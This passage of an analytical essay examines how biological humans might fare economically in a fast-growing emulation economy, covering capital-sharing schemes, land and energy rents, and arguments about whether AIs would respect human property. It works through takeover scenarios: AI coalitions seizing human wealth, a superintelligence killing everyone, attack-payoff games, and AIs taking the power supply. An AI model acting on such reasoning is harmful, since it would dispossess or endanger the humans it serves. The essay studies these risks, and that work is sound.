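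Peers on average stayed rich throughout Britain's Industrial Revolution and for decades afterwards. Their later losses were large in both absolute and relative terms, but other rich people lost ground too. Cummins's *Where Is the Middle Class?* (2021), which uses every English death and probate record from 1892 to 1992, shows the richest 1%'s share of the country's wealth falling from 73% to 20%. Factory owners were also among the rich, so the peers' losses can't be explained only by industrialists overtaking landowners.

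Inheritance taxes may explain part of the fall, but Bond and Morton think tax avoidance mattered more than earlier historians allowed. If peers gave property away before they died or moved it where the courts did not count it, the records exaggerate how much their families lost. New titles for successful businessmen could instead make the old families look richer than they were.

The British case is therefore only weak evidence that owners of old capital lose out when a new kind appears. It is better evidence that rentiers can do well for a long time and then lose much of their wealth when taxes and politics change. It also covers very little growth by the standards of an em economy. At 2% a year, output doubles every 35 years, so a century and a half of industrialisation amounts to about four doublings. An em economy could double four times in four months, and 24 times in two years.

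The aristocracy's record is less reassuring for everyone else. Cummins found that the typical English person died owning almost nothing throughout the century, even as the richest people's share of wealth fell.

### People who have only their labour

In his talk, Hanson says people without enough assets, insurance or sharing arrangements "will be out of money and starve". He recommends making those arrangements beforehand. When asked whether societies will do this, he says some have in the past and others haven't, and he expects the same variation in the future.

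Many people in rich countries would start with too little invested to live on. Trammell and Patel report that about 25% of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42% owned no stocks in 2022. Housing makes up about half of the wealth held by the poorest half of Americans. An ordinary house is a poor investment for an automated economy because it does not help to make computers, robots or energy, and because much of its value comes from being close to other people's jobs.

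Young people today start with little, save from their wages and live on those savings when they are old. Children born after wages disappeared would own only what their parents or the state gave them. Anyone who wasted an inheritance could never earn it back, and neither could their children. Trammell and Patel suggest that governments may have to limit how fast people can spend their capital, much as they now stop people from drawing their pensions early.

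Buying assets once is therefore not enough to support biological humans as a group. Each generation has to leave the next enough to live on, or somebody else has to provide it.

### Schemes for sharing the capital

Governments could give people an income without giving them any capital. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do nearly any job, would give governments less reason to care about their citizens, and that radical equalising measures are unlikely. But it grants that a government could cover people's material needs with a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Alexander is more hopeful about equality, and thinks it fairly likely that voters would tax large fortunes enough to make them grow more slowly than the economy.

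A basic income preserves people's share of output only if it grows with the economy. If output doubles every year, a fixed payment that starts at 10% of output is worth about 0.01% of it ten years later. That may still be enough to live on if the price of necessities doesn't rise. People could also invest part of it. In Alexander's example, investments grow a thousandfold in a year and everyone gets $50,000. Someone who invests half has $25 million the following year, while someone who spends everything has only the next payment.

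Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, rank the main proposals by how much control they give people over the capital. Charity from the owners of the robots ranks lowest, and Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on it. A basic income gives citizens a little control through their votes. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns shares in companies and pays out the dividends, which it keeps receiving even if a company moves abroad. Universal basic capital goes further by giving each citizen their own shares.

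Trammell and Ho's most extreme option adds kill switches, which would let citizens shut down some of the equipment they own. Workers today can strike if a government or employer ignores them. People whose labour is worthless can't, but they could turn off a factory. Trammell and Ho acknowledge the dangers and offer the idea mainly to show how far control could go. An em economy would add another difficulty, because the equipment might be keeping people alive.

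They also suggest that a basic income could last without such measures, because rich countries already support many people whose work the economy does not value highly, including the elderly and the disabled. But working people pay for much of that support and expect to grow old themselves, and neither would be true of ems.

Growiec and colleagues favour spreading either the ownership of capital or the income from it, because in their model nearly all income eventually goes to physical capital such as computers and robots. Taxes on AI services could help at first but would raise less and less as those services' share of income shrank. A tax on capital that pays for a basic income could in principle produce the same incomes as shared ownership, but capital owners would still have a reason to hide assets, move them abroad or lobby for the payments to grow more slowly than their profits.

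They add that people must not be able to sell their basic capital. Otherwise the poorest would sell first, and ownership would become concentrated again. This rule would also protect people from spending themselves into starvation.

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) compares some of these policies in a computer model. It measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and 1 when one person owns everything. Wealth taxes cut the coefficient from about 0.63 to 0.15, even though the model lets owners avoid the tax and move capital abroad. An income tax that funds a basic income leaves it almost unchanged. If the state promises a basic income without raising enough tax to fund it, its debt grows uncontrollably. The effect of a real wealth tax would depend on how easily owners could escape it, which cannot be determined by simulation alone.

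Rapid growth would make it easier for investors to escape taxes. Trammell and Patel consider an investor with equal amounts in two countries, one of which raises its taxes. If she sends all new investment to the other country, it will hold twice as much of her capital as the first after about a decade at returns of 5% a year, or after at most a year at returns of 100%. At the higher rate, a government would have very little time to notice the loss and negotiate with its neighbours.

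Public ownership avoids part of this problem but can suffer from the same leakage as private investment. Growiec and colleagues describe a proposal to require large companies to transfer part of their stock to a public fund that everyone owns equally. If most growth came from small private firms, the fund would miss it until those firms became large. The fund would have to include new companies from the start and reinvest enough of its dividends to keep its share from shrinking.

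A national fund would also leave out people in countries with little capital to share. Poor countries have been catching up by importing machines and know-how that make their workers more productive, and Trammell and Patel expect this to slow or stop when workers are no longer needed. Natural resources would not make up for this lost growth soon. They earn about 5% of the world's income, and foreigners own much of the natural resources in poor countries, including about half of those in South Africa.

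## The price of land and energy for human use

If investments double every month, a person can retire on $4,800, but only if food and housing stay at today's prices. Those prices may rise. Em factories could make clothes, medicines and computers ever more cheaply, but they can't make more land or sunlight, which humans need to grow food.

*Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) argues that if the digital economy grew enormously while food stayed scarce, most people might not survive on their relatively tiny incomes. It cites the role of biofuels in recent famines, when motorists and hungry people bid for the same crops. Korinek also expects prices to fall faster for the things machines need than for the things humans need. Measuring growth by the price of computing would therefore overstate how much more bread a human could buy.

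### Rent when workers can multiply

Two centuries ago, the economist David Ricardo explained rent as the advantage of a piece of land over the best land that is still free. In *The Henry George Portfolio*, Owens gives the example of a frontier where an acre by the river yields a crop worth $5,000 a year after expenses, while a free acre further out yields $2,000 for the same work. A farmer would pay up to $3,000 a year for the riverside acre. Once the free land is gone, farmers bid against one another for what is left, and rents rise further.

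In a Malthusian economy, competition holds down what workers and machines earn, but nobody can make more land, so landowners collect much of the gain from growth. "Land" here is meant in the broad sense used by the nineteenth-century reformer Henry George, which Astral Codex Ten's *Does Georgism Work?* summarizes as everything except human beings and the things they produce. It includes sunlight, water and minerals.

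Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, puts this into a production function:

Y = A · L^a · K^b · W^c

Here W is land and the three exponents add up to 1. If landowners receive what their land adds to output, they collect a share c of total output. About 5% of the world's income today comes from natural resources. If c stayed at 5%, total rent would double every time output did.

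In Barnett's scenario, so many AI systems bid for land to house their hardware that food becomes expensive. He guesses that human wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. He thinks humans could still avoid starvation by living on dividends, welfare or charity. Those incomes would have to cover food at the higher prices.

### What one hectare can support

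Averaged over day, night and the seasons, about 200 watts of sunlight reach each square metre of ground. A hectare (10,000 square metres) therefore receives about 2 megawatts, and solar panels that convert 20% of this would supply 400 kilowatts. In his 1994 essay, Hanson describes an em with a human-shaped body 7 millimetres tall that thinks and moves about 260 times as fast as a person. Each such em uses about 16 watts, so one hectare of panels would power about 25,000 of them.

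The world has about 1.6 billion hectares of cropland and 8.3 billion people, or roughly 2,000 square metres per person. Solar panels on that area would power 5,000 of Hanson's ems. According to Alexander's *Book Review*, the price of a cheeseburger could support thousands of ems for their entire lifetimes. This is less far-fetched than it sounds, because the beef in a burger takes about 50 square metres of land for a year, most of it pasture, and the same area of solar panels would power about 400 em lifetimes of 80 subjective years each.

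Some of these inputs overstate the ems' advantage. Solar farms leave gaps between rows of panels, so a hectare yields only about 130 kilowatts, a third of the 400 assumed above, which is enough for about 8,000 ems. The average diet also uses a lot of land to feed animals, whereas a hectare of wheat at average yields provides enough calories for about 13 people. With both corrections, the land that feeds one person could power about 600 ems. Sunlight also varies by location, and northern Europe gets only about half the average.

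The 16-watt figure is much less certain, because it assumes nanomechanical computers that nobody has built. In the contract lawyer example, a mind on today's hardware used about 400 watts at human speed. A hectare of solar panels could power 1,000 of those minds, or four if they ran at 260 times human speed. The LessWrong memo estimates that a single em would need 20,000 AI chips, which would draw at least 14 megawatts and require 35 hectares of panels. That much cropland feeds 175 people, and no worker's output would justify using that much land and power.

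Although a field can support more ems than humans, ems would get it only if somebody outbid the farmer. Suppose that electricity sells for ten cents a kilowatt-hour and that solar panels cost a dollar per watt of peak output and last 30 years. Panels covering the 2,000 square metres that feed one person would earn $70,000 a year. At 5% interest they would cost about $26,000 a year, leaving up to $44,000 for the landowner. A human who spends $3,650 a year on food couldn't match that.

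But by Ricardo's argument, the farmer is safe as long as there is empty desert. Other investors would put panels there, and competition would push the price of electricity down towards the cost of the panels, or about four cents a kilowatt-hour. A solar company would then have little reason to pay a high rent for a wheat field. High interest rates would also discourage building solar farms. At 70%, the panels would cost $280,000 a year, and nobody would install them until they became much cheaper or electricity became much more expensive.

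### How long the empty land would last

Hanson expects ems to leave most of the planet alone because they gain so much from living close together. An em running at 1,000 times human speed would wait a tenth of a subjective second for a reply from a colleague 10 kilometres away, and about 40 seconds for one from across the United States. Alexander calculates that an hour's flight would feel like forty days to the same em.

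Hanson also expects ems to choose sites that suit their cooling systems. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, he places em cities nearer the poles and by the sea, perhaps starting in Norway. These cities would have no space to spare for humans. A commenter on Hanson's Overcoming Bias post *Me in The Futurist* doubts that cheap land would be much of a priority for such cities. If the commenter is right, low prices alone would not draw ems into the countryside.

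Rapid growth would also protect remote places. If the economy doubles every month, goods that spend a month at sea have to sell for twice as much to be worth sending. A mine or farm far from the cities would have trouble competing with closer ones.

Evidence from 2026 also suggests that computing needs particular kinds of land. Fair Observer describes data centre developers competing for permitted sites near existing power lines, since a county may need a decade of upgrades before it can receive more power. Land without a connection is much less useful to them. Water is more worrying for humans, because people already hold rights to most of it in the dry western United States. Fair Observer cautions that the year's market movements don't prove its wider claim that investors are moving money into physical bottlenecks.

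Even if ems crowd into cities, they could still take up land elsewhere, because a city's power can come from far away. Hanson writes that billions of tiny ems could live in one high-rise if it had enough power and cooling. One billion of them would use 16 gigawatts, which would require 400 square kilometres of panels. As cropland, that area would feed 200,000 people. Ems may hate travelling because a trip can take forty subjective days, but they wouldn't need to live near the panels.

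Humanity now uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts. Supplying all of it from solar panels that produce 40 watts per square metre would take about 500,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Spain. The table shows how many times energy use could double before the panels filled each larger area.

| Area available for panels | Size | Doublings of today's energy use |
|---|---|---|
| Deserts and other barren land | 28 million km² | 6 |
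| All land | 149 million km² | 8 |
| All land and sea | 510 million km² | 10 |
| Space, capturing all the sun's light | n/a | 42 |

These numbers of doublings would equal months if energy use doubled every month, or years if it doubled every year. At the monthly rate, the deserts would be full after about six months, well within the year or two that Hanson's em era would last.

Energy use might well grow more slowly than output. If it doubled only once for every two doublings of output, each limit would take twice as long to reach. An em economy that started with 1% of today's energy use could double its use almost seven more times before reaching each limit than one that started at today's level. Nuclear power would take up far less land, although it would release more heat.

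The sea has room and cold water, but using all of it would allow only two more doublings. Space has far more room, if ems can get there fast enough. In a talk, Hanson calls the opportunity cost of a one-year trip to Mars "just ridiculous" when the economy doubles every month, since the money could have grown 4,096-fold at home. Earth orbit is only minutes away by rocket. But a signal to a high orbit and back takes a quarter of a second, or four minutes to an em at 1,000 times human speed, so orbital computers would suit slower ems better. To relieve the pressure on land, industry in space would have to grow about as fast as industry on Earth.

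### Buying land later, or owning it already

Suppose no empty land is left and landowners still collect 5% of output. When output doubles, the rent on each hectare doubles too. The price of each hectare also doubles if interest rates and expected growth stay the same.

An investor who could afford 100 hectares at this point might instead keep her money in shares. Her shares grow as fast as the economy, which doubles every month, but she spends half of each return.

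| Months later | Her wealth | Price of land | Land she could buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 times the start | 1 times the start | 100 hectares |
| 6 | 8 | 64 | 12.5 |
| 12 | 64 | 4,096 | 1.6 |
| 18 | 512 | 262,144 | 0.195 |
| 24 | 4,096 | 16.8 million | 0.024 |

After 18 months she is 512 times richer but can't quite afford the 2,000 square metres of land that feed one person. If the economy doubled yearly, she would reach this point after 18 years.

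Someone who buys food instead of land could have the same problem. If her food bill doubled whenever her investments did, the returns would only cancel out the price rises. If the bill started at $3,650 a year, savings of $4,800 would last about 16 months, the same as if she held cash and prices never changed.

The food bill would not rise that fast at first, because rent is only a small part of it. Renting 2,000 square metres of American cropland costs about $80 a year. Rents would have to double five or six times before they made up half of a food bill that started at $3,650. After that, food prices would follow land prices closely.

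A person who bought the 100 hectares at the start would still own 100 hectares after two years, however slowly the rest of her wealth grew. American cropland now sells for roughly $14,000 a hectare, so enough land to feed one person costs about $2,800. That is a cheap precaution. Hanson's 1994 advice to hold real estate makes more sense for farmland than for an ordinary house. But investors who expected a shortage would bid up prices well before the empty land ran out, so a buyer would need to act early.

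People who own land outright could still lose it to taxes or to a government that took it by law or force. An ordinary property tax might do little damage, because an owner who paid a 1% annual tax by selling land would lose 1% of it each year, however fast the price rose. A tax like the one Henry George proposed, which takes the whole rent, would be far harder on someone who used her land only to feed herself. Sharing the proceeds equally among all minds would not help her much, because ems could number in the trillions.

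### When rents would not keep up with output

These results depend on land keeping a constant share of spending. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, shows why it might not. In Song's model, people buy automated goods, the use of something in fixed supply such as land, and everything else. Total rent is then

rent = k × (all resources − resources spent on automated goods)

where k measures how much people value land relative to everything else. Making automated goods cheaper raises rents only if people end up spending less on them in total. If the price halves and people buy three times as much, spending goes up and rents fall. Song therefore rejects the general claim that AI raises land rents.

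Employers might well buy far more ems if ems became cheaper, which would lower rents in this model. But Song assumes that making automated goods takes no land. Ems need land for power, at least while that power is solar, so a large increase in their number would add to the competition for farmland.

Rents would also rise more slowly if ems found ways to get more output from each hectare. If rents doubled only once for every two doublings of output, the investor in the table could spend half her returns and still afford the same 100 hectares. More efficient computers might not slow the rise in rents, since owners may respond by running more of them. Progress in growing food would help humans more directly.

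### Food from less land

A person eating 2,500 calories a day uses about 120 watts. The 2,000 square metres of cropland that supply an average diet receive 400,000 watts of sunlight, so sunlight could be turned into food much more efficiently.

| Way of feeding one person | Land or panels needed | Ems the same area would power |
|---|---|---|
| Average diet today | 2,000 m² | 5,000 |
| Wheat alone, in fields | 770 m² | 1,900 |
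| Wheat indoors, under lamps | 150 m² | 375 |
| Bacteria fed on hydrogen | 15 m² | 38 |
| Perfect conversion of electricity into food | 3 m² | 7 or 8 |

The indoor wheat figure assumes that about 2% of the electricity ends up as food energy, so each person needs about 6 kilowatts. That electricity would cost about $5,300 a year at ten cents a kilowatt-hour, not counting the building and its cooling. The figure for bacteria assumes that a fifth of the electricity ends up as food, which is hoped for but not established in large-scale production. Even with perfect technology, a human body would need at least about 120 watts, whereas Hanson's em uses 16 watts and experiences 260 subjective years each calendar year.

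Indoor farming needs electricity instead of fields. If electricity became scarce, a person who bought it month by month would be no safer than one who rented a field. She would be safer if she owned solar panels and the land under them.

Efficient food production would also make it cheaper to set land aside for humans. The solar panels needed to grow enough wheat indoors for all 8.3 billion people would cover about 1.2 million square kilometres, less than 1% of the world's land. People would also need living space, but the total could still be small. If ems had filled the rest of the land and their energy use was doubling every month, taking over those panels would let them keep growing for about nine more hours. Taking all of today's cropland instead would give them about five days.

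Ems as a group would gain very little growth by taking the land humans need. But a firm deciding whether to bid for a field would consider the rent it could earn there, and once growth had stopped, that rent could continue for as long as the sun shone.

### Humans who choose to sell

Humans could lose their habitat by choosing to sell it. At today's American price, 100 hectares of cropland cost $1.4 million. After twelve doublings they would sell for $5.7 billion, and many farmers would accept much less. An owner could sell 99 hectares and still feed a family of five from the one left. But a family that sold everything and then spent half its returns, like the investor in the table, could not buy back enough land to feed one person after 18 months of monthly doubling.

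Song also gives a formula for how much of a scarce good people end up using:

share of land used = (1 − δ) × share of other purchasing power + δ × share of land owned

δ is the fraction of spending that goes on land, once people have paid for automated goods. If humans owned all the land and almost nothing else, and δ was 5%, they would use 5% of the land and let ems have the rest. If 5% of the world's ice-free land were divided among everyone alive today, each person would get about 780 square metres, just enough to grow a diet of wheat. The formula doesn't reserve the land people need to survive, so with a smaller δ, humans would keep too little to feed themselves from ordinary fields. Real landowners would presumably keep enough, unless they expected to buy food elsewhere.

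Some people would sell their land because they had become ems and no longer needed it. Hanson suggests that such a person could be "effectively immortal" if they resisted being copied. On his hypothetical hardware, an em running at human speed would need about 0.06 watts, so the money from selling one small farm could support it for a very long time. Selling may be good for that person, but it doesn't preserve a habitat for biological humans.

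Land sales could also make life harder for those who stay. If nine out of ten families in a valley sold their land to a solar company, the tenth would still own its farm but might lose the school, the hospital and the neighbours who helped maintain the irrigation channels. Children born later to the families who sold would have no land to inherit from their parents.

Governments could forbid humans to sell land to ems or to companies that ems control. This would stop one generation from selling what the next would need to live on. The ban would also have to cover long leases, since a 99-year lease would outlast nearly everyone alive when the owner signed it. But the ban would also stop people from using their most valuable asset to pay for medicine or to become ems. A milder rule could require owners to keep only enough land to feed each member of the household, including children. At 2,000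 square metres a person, a family of five with 100 hectares could sell 99 of them.

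## Why emulations might respect human property

Hanson has argued since 1994 that ems would have good reason to respect human property, because they would rely on the same laws to protect their property from one another. In an emulation economy, ems would soon outnumber humans, think much faster than them and run the factories and power stations. If ems agreed among themselves to take human property, humans could probably not stop them.

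### Short people, tall people and retirees

Hanson asks in his 1994 essay what would happen if ems refused to repay their loans and seized other people's capital. He compares this to short people getting together one night to kill all the tall people. Many groups in any society could take over by force if they coordinated, but they rarely try. Short people have tall friends, and they know that blond people might be next week's victims and that nobody could say where the killing would stop.

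He observes that violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations, or slaves and their masters. He therefore advises humans to let ems live and work among them and to share the same institutions for lending and trade. He thinks it would be a mistake to banish ems to space or the oceans, or to tax them especially heavily. Yet in the same essay he suggests taxing ems and their copies to support humans who lose out. These two pieces of advice are consistent only if the tax is light, and a light tax might be enough once the em economy was large.

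By 2009 Hanson was relying more on law and less on friendship. In a blog post quoted in Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values*, he compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they care mainly that the locals are "law-abiding enough to respect our property rights". He thinks that if the robots keep the peace with humans through the same law they use among themselves, a human's retirement income should buy a comfortable place from which to watch their world.

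Countries that attract foreign retirees do not always treat them the same as locals. Thailand enforces foreigners' contracts but generally bars them from owning land. Retirees there can go home if the law changes, but humans in an emulation economy would have nowhere else to go.

Hanson's 2016 version, which Bryan Caplan quotes on Econlib, combines the two earlier ones. He writes that "a reasonable hope" is that humans become the retirees of the em world. Ems may be reluctant to rob or kill humans if both groups rely on the same or closely connected legal, financial and political systems and ems keep many direct social ties to humans. When Caplan objected that even a small risk in each em generation would soon add up, Hanson replied that "a reasonable hope" is quite different from "don't worry".

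The social ties between ems and humans look fragile. To an em running at 1,000 times human speed, a five-second greeting from a human friend would last nearly an hour and a half. One calendar year after the two last shared a life, the em would have lived another 1,000 years. Most ems would also be copies of the same few hundred people, so they would remember only those people's families and friends.

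Shared finance might give ems a more lasting reason to respect human property. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) cites a randomised trial in which Israelis who were given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. This result might not apply to ems, because Israelis and Palestinians can hurt each other, while humans might have no way to hurt ems.

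Humans would also have allies among the ems. Some ems would stop working and run slowly, living on their savings, and they would want the law to protect property owners who no longer produce anything. In 1994 Hanson suggested that an em might go mad, or lose the ability to learn new skills, after a few hundred or a few thousand subjective years. At 1,000 times human speed, a few hundred subjective years pass in a few months, so some ems could reach retirement age within the first year.

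Retirement would be cheap for ems because they could run slowly. At a thousandth of human speed, the em lawyer could live on 5% interest from savings of $78, about a week's wages. Even badly paid ems could afford to retire, and retired ems might come to outnumber working ones.

However, selection might leave mostly ems who are frugal and relaxed about death. When such an em's skills went out of date, she might stop running, and her employer could start a fresh copy from an old backup. She would have no retirement to protect, so if most ems were like her, humans would have few allies in defending property rights.

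### Property as a focal point

Guive Assadi gives the fullest recent version of the argument in *The case for AI property rights*, an essay he last revised in January 2026. He is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI laboratories. He writes about AI systems in general, but his reasoning also applies to ems.

He treats secure property as a focal point, an arrangement that many parties keep to because each expects the others to keep to it. His argument runs as follows:

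1. AIs earn wages, own property and trade, so each of them depends on the others to respect what it owns.
2. If a coalition of AIs took everything that humans own, the rest would learn that a strong enough group can cancel anyone's ownership.
3. Each AI would then fear that it might be next. Even one that felt safe would find less to buy, because others would work and invest less.
4. The AIs would lose more this way than they gained from the humans, so they leave human property alone.

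Assadi illustrates this with Alaska, whose wealth he estimates at roughly $1 trillion, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could take it. They have enough votes to amend the constitution and strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a civil war. They refrain partly out of affection for Alaskans, but Assadi thinks the main reason is that Americans everywhere would stop trusting that their own property was safe if Alaska's were seized.

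The figures support his argument. Shared among all other Americans, $1 trillion comes to about $3,000 each. American households own roughly $180 trillion, so if the seizure cut the value of everyone else's property by 0.6%, the other states would be poorer overall.

This reasoning doesn't require humans to work, or AIs to like humans, share their values or fear their weapons. Assadi doubts that respect for property is an instinct. Hunter-gatherers expect a good hunter to share his kill, and they may mock, shun or even murder him if he refuses. If humans learned to respect property because it was useful, minds very unlike theirs could learn to respect it too. His example is an AI that wants only paperclips. It might prefer to own the whole world and turn it into paperclips, but since revolution is risky, it could instead get a job and buy paperclips with its wages.

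An AI that owns nothing has no such reason to respect human property, so Assadi wants AIs to have the right to earn wages, make contracts and hold property. Humans could then no longer own the AIs, but in the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he says they could still own land and the companies that supply AIs with chips and data. In Hanson's scenario, most ems own themselves, so humans have already given up owning them.

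### What ems would gain and lose by robbing humans

Suppose the em lawyers decide to stop paying their human lenders. Each owes about $14,200 for her hardware and pays 5% interest, so each saves $710 a year. But the hardware lasts only five years, and anyone who wants to replace it or make another copy needs a new loan. If frightened lenders then charge 10%, the interest on each new loan is $1,420 a year, $710 more than before, which cancels the saving.

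Lenders would ask for higher interest rates if they concluded that ems break their promises. But if the new lenders were ems and concluded that ems break promises only to humans, rates might not rise.

The temptation to rob humans would also depend on how much they owned. If ems could seize all human wealth without damaging it, they would come out ahead unless the value of their own property fell by more than

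human share of wealth ÷ em share of wealth

The table applies this to the earlier example in which humans start with 99% of all wealth and spend half their returns, ems reinvest everything, and the economy doubles every month.

| Months | Human share of wealth | Fall in the value of em property that would cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | No fall could be large enough |
| 12 | 61% | No fall could be large enough |
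| 16 | 28% | 39% |
| 20 | 9% | 10% |
| 24 | 2.4% | 2.4% |

As humans' share of wealth shrank, they would find it harder to outbid ems for land, but ems would also have less to gain from robbing them. The temptation would be greatest in the first year, when the ems' own property would be worth too little for a loss of confidence in property rights to matter to them. But that is also when humans would be most likely to control the police, the armies and the electricity supply.

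### Other places to draw the line

A focal point protects humans only if AIs can't easily agree on a different one. Assadi considers three alternatives.

AIs might settle on a property system that protects only a single superintelligence. An AI that could kill everyone and then build all it needed would have no use for others' trust. Assadi thinks such an AI would require a runaway improvement in AI software, and he estimates the likelihood of one using a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth. In the model, progress accelerates if software efficiency doubles more than once each time total research effort doubles. Assadi thinks there is about an even chance that efficiency has done so in recent years. But a runaway would happen too fast for anyone to build many more chips, and the AI would have to produce all its own data, so he puts the chance of one at 5–10%. Otherwise, AIs would become powerful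 gradually and come to depend on human property law.

AIs that are extremely good at coordinating might instead recognise only one another's property. If they could coordinate perfectly, they would not need property rights at all. Assadi replies that even fully rational parties struggle to prove how strong they are without giving away an advantage, and to bind their future selves. AIs might share their code to show that they mean what they promise, but neural networks are too opaque for that to prove much. They might jointly build another AI to enforce a treaty, but one party could hide a back door in it.

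Assadi adds that a large gap in skill need not lead to robbery. Amazon is far better organised than a man selling ice cream on the beach, yet it does not rob him. But Amazon does not run the courts or the police, and ems eventually might.

The remaining possibility is that all AIs own property and no humans do. Assadi points out that most ways of dividing up the world never lead to war, and he expects coalitions that mix humans with AIs. He thinks the division between humans and AIs would become dangerous if humans kept AIs as slaves. In 1804, for example, after the Haitian revolution, the new ruler ordered the killing of all the French in the country.

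This third line is probably the hardest to dismiss in the case of ems. Hanson's blond people have reason to worry because dividing a population by height is arbitrary, and hair colour would do just as well. The difference between a living body and a program is much less arbitrary. An em can't turn into a biological human, so an em who votes to rob all biological humans doesn't risk being robbed on the same grounds.

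On AXRP, Assadi puts the chance of something like human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5 to 10% if AIs get property rights and perhaps twice that if they don't. This is a rough judgement with no calculation behind it. Much of the risk comes from a single AI, or a tightly coordinated group, rapidly overtaking the rest of the world, which property rights could not prevent. The estimate leaves out smaller losses, though Assadi expects wars and revolutions to continue and some people to lose their property in them.

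### Peace through trade

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, also want AIs to have property rights, but they expect trade to keep the peace. They start from a game in which humans and an AI with different goals can either attack each other or leave each other alone, with numerical payoffs for how well each side does.

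| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans leave AI alone** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Humans and the AI are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If the AI attacks, humans get 1,000 by fighting back and nothing otherwise. If it doesn't, they get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding off. The AI faces the same choice, so both attack and get 1,000 each, though each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked.

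Salib and Goldstein propose many small contracts rather than a single contract not to attack, because no court would be left to enforce that one after a successful attack. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing power, and a court could enforce that deal. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 trades both have more than the 5,000 they could have won by attacking. Peace then becomes the best choice for each side, as long as it expects the other to keep the peace too.

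This calculation gives trades in the distant future the same weight as trades today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just require more trades. But if each trade is worth more than 0.06% less than the one before, the total never reaches 5,000. To reach it at an interest rate of 5% a year, the two sides would have to trade about twice a week. At 832%, the rate that corresponds to the economy doubling every month, they would have to trade about 38 times a day, unless the gains from each trade grew along with the economy. The payoffs are only illustrative, but very fast growth makes patience harder to sustain.

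The bigger difficulty is that humans need something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that human labour could stay valuable even if AIs did every job better. They imagine Alice, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She still pays Betty $300 to do it, because doing it herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. Similarly, an AI short of computer chips might pay humans to maintain its servers, since humans don't need chips to live.

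Salib and Goldstein accept that this fails if AIs are short of something humans also need, such as energy. An AI would then do the work itself and have a strong incentive to take the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". A crowded em economy comes close to this case, because the field that feeds one person could power thousands of Hanson's ems. Humans could still sell their land, but only once, and when they had nothing left to trade, Salib and Goldstein write, property and contract rights for AIs would "generate no human safety".

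They would also deny AIs the right to copy themselves without oversight, warning that copies might coordinate so easily that the incentives for peace would stop working. Hanson's ems, however, copy themselves whenever it is profitable, and this copying drives the Malthusian economy.

Even without trade, weak parties have some bargaining power because war destroys resources. In an example from Salib and Goldstein, a war destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer a settlement that gives them more. If ems instead have a 99% chance of winning, they can expect 79.2%, so they should still accept a peace that leaves humans with up to 20.8%. If the war would also destroy only 1% of resources, humans could get no more than about 2%. Assadi's argument is less demanding, because it would protect humans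 who could neither work nor fight.

### The law in 2026

Assadi's first step is not yet true. As Salib and Goldstein describe the law in 2026, an AI system has no legal rights or duties, however capable it is. It can't own anything or make an enforceable contract. It belongs to whoever made it, and its owner may copy, change or delete it, take anything it earns, and break promises to it without penalty.

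No court has ruled on the legal status of an em, because nobody has made one. Under these rules, an em would presumably be software owned by the company that scanned the brain, even if it remembered buying a house.

Lawmakers could change this without inventing a new kind of right. Corporations are not human either, and almost every country lets them own property, make contracts and sue. Salib and Goldstein recommend giving AIs the same rights before they become powerful enough to be dangerous. Humans could still make AIs work for nothing at that stage, so choosing to pay them would give AIs more reason to believe that humans meant to keep the peace. Assadi would wait until AIs' goals stay fairly constant across situations, which he doesn't think was true of the systems available in January 2026.

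### Protecting only those who are useful

Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, challenges the idea that robbing humans would frighten anyone else. People need property rights so that they will work and invest, he says, but these humans would do neither. AIs could protect property rights only for those who still do something useful, and a working AI would have no reason to feel threatened by that.

Assadi replies that every AI will one day be obsolete. The weakest working AIs may be useful now, but better ones will replace them, leaving them with savings and no job, like the humans. A rule that those who don't work shall not eat would then harm these AIs too.

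If AIs could avoid this fate by upgrading themselves, Assadi asks, why couldn't humans upgrade too? Humans could become ems, for instance. But this would not save a habitat for biological humans, because people who became ems would no longer need one.

Filan then supposes that the best AIs, which do 60% of the work, will never become obsolete. Assadi thinks they would still have to consider the weaker AIs that do the other 40%, which might strike or demand higher wages if they feared for their savings. Filan answers that the best AIs could kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the same computers. Assadi says the weaker AIs could threaten to destroy those computers first, and that an economy may always need small, cheap minds for simple jobs.

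Assadi's reply therefore depends on technology improving enough to make today's workers obsolete. Those workers must have savings by then and care what happens to them. They must also believe that the rule that spared humans will be the one that spares them. Em retirees might have a simpler option, a law that protects all ems whether they work or not. Such a law would give them the protection they want without covering humans.

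### How humans treat animals

Humans mostly take what they want from less capable animals. On AXRP, Assadi argues that this happens because animals can't make deals. He borrows the researcher Katja Grace's example of ants, which could do useful work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, if anyone could explain the job and what they would get in return. Humans can understand an offer, so AIs could bargain with them.

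Filan points out that animals understand very well that they don't want to die. People could leave pigs alone without pigs understanding contracts, yet they kill pigs because they taste good. Assadi answers that animals don't reciprocate. They kill one another, and pigs and cattle sometimes kill people, so there is no general rule against killing for humans to join.

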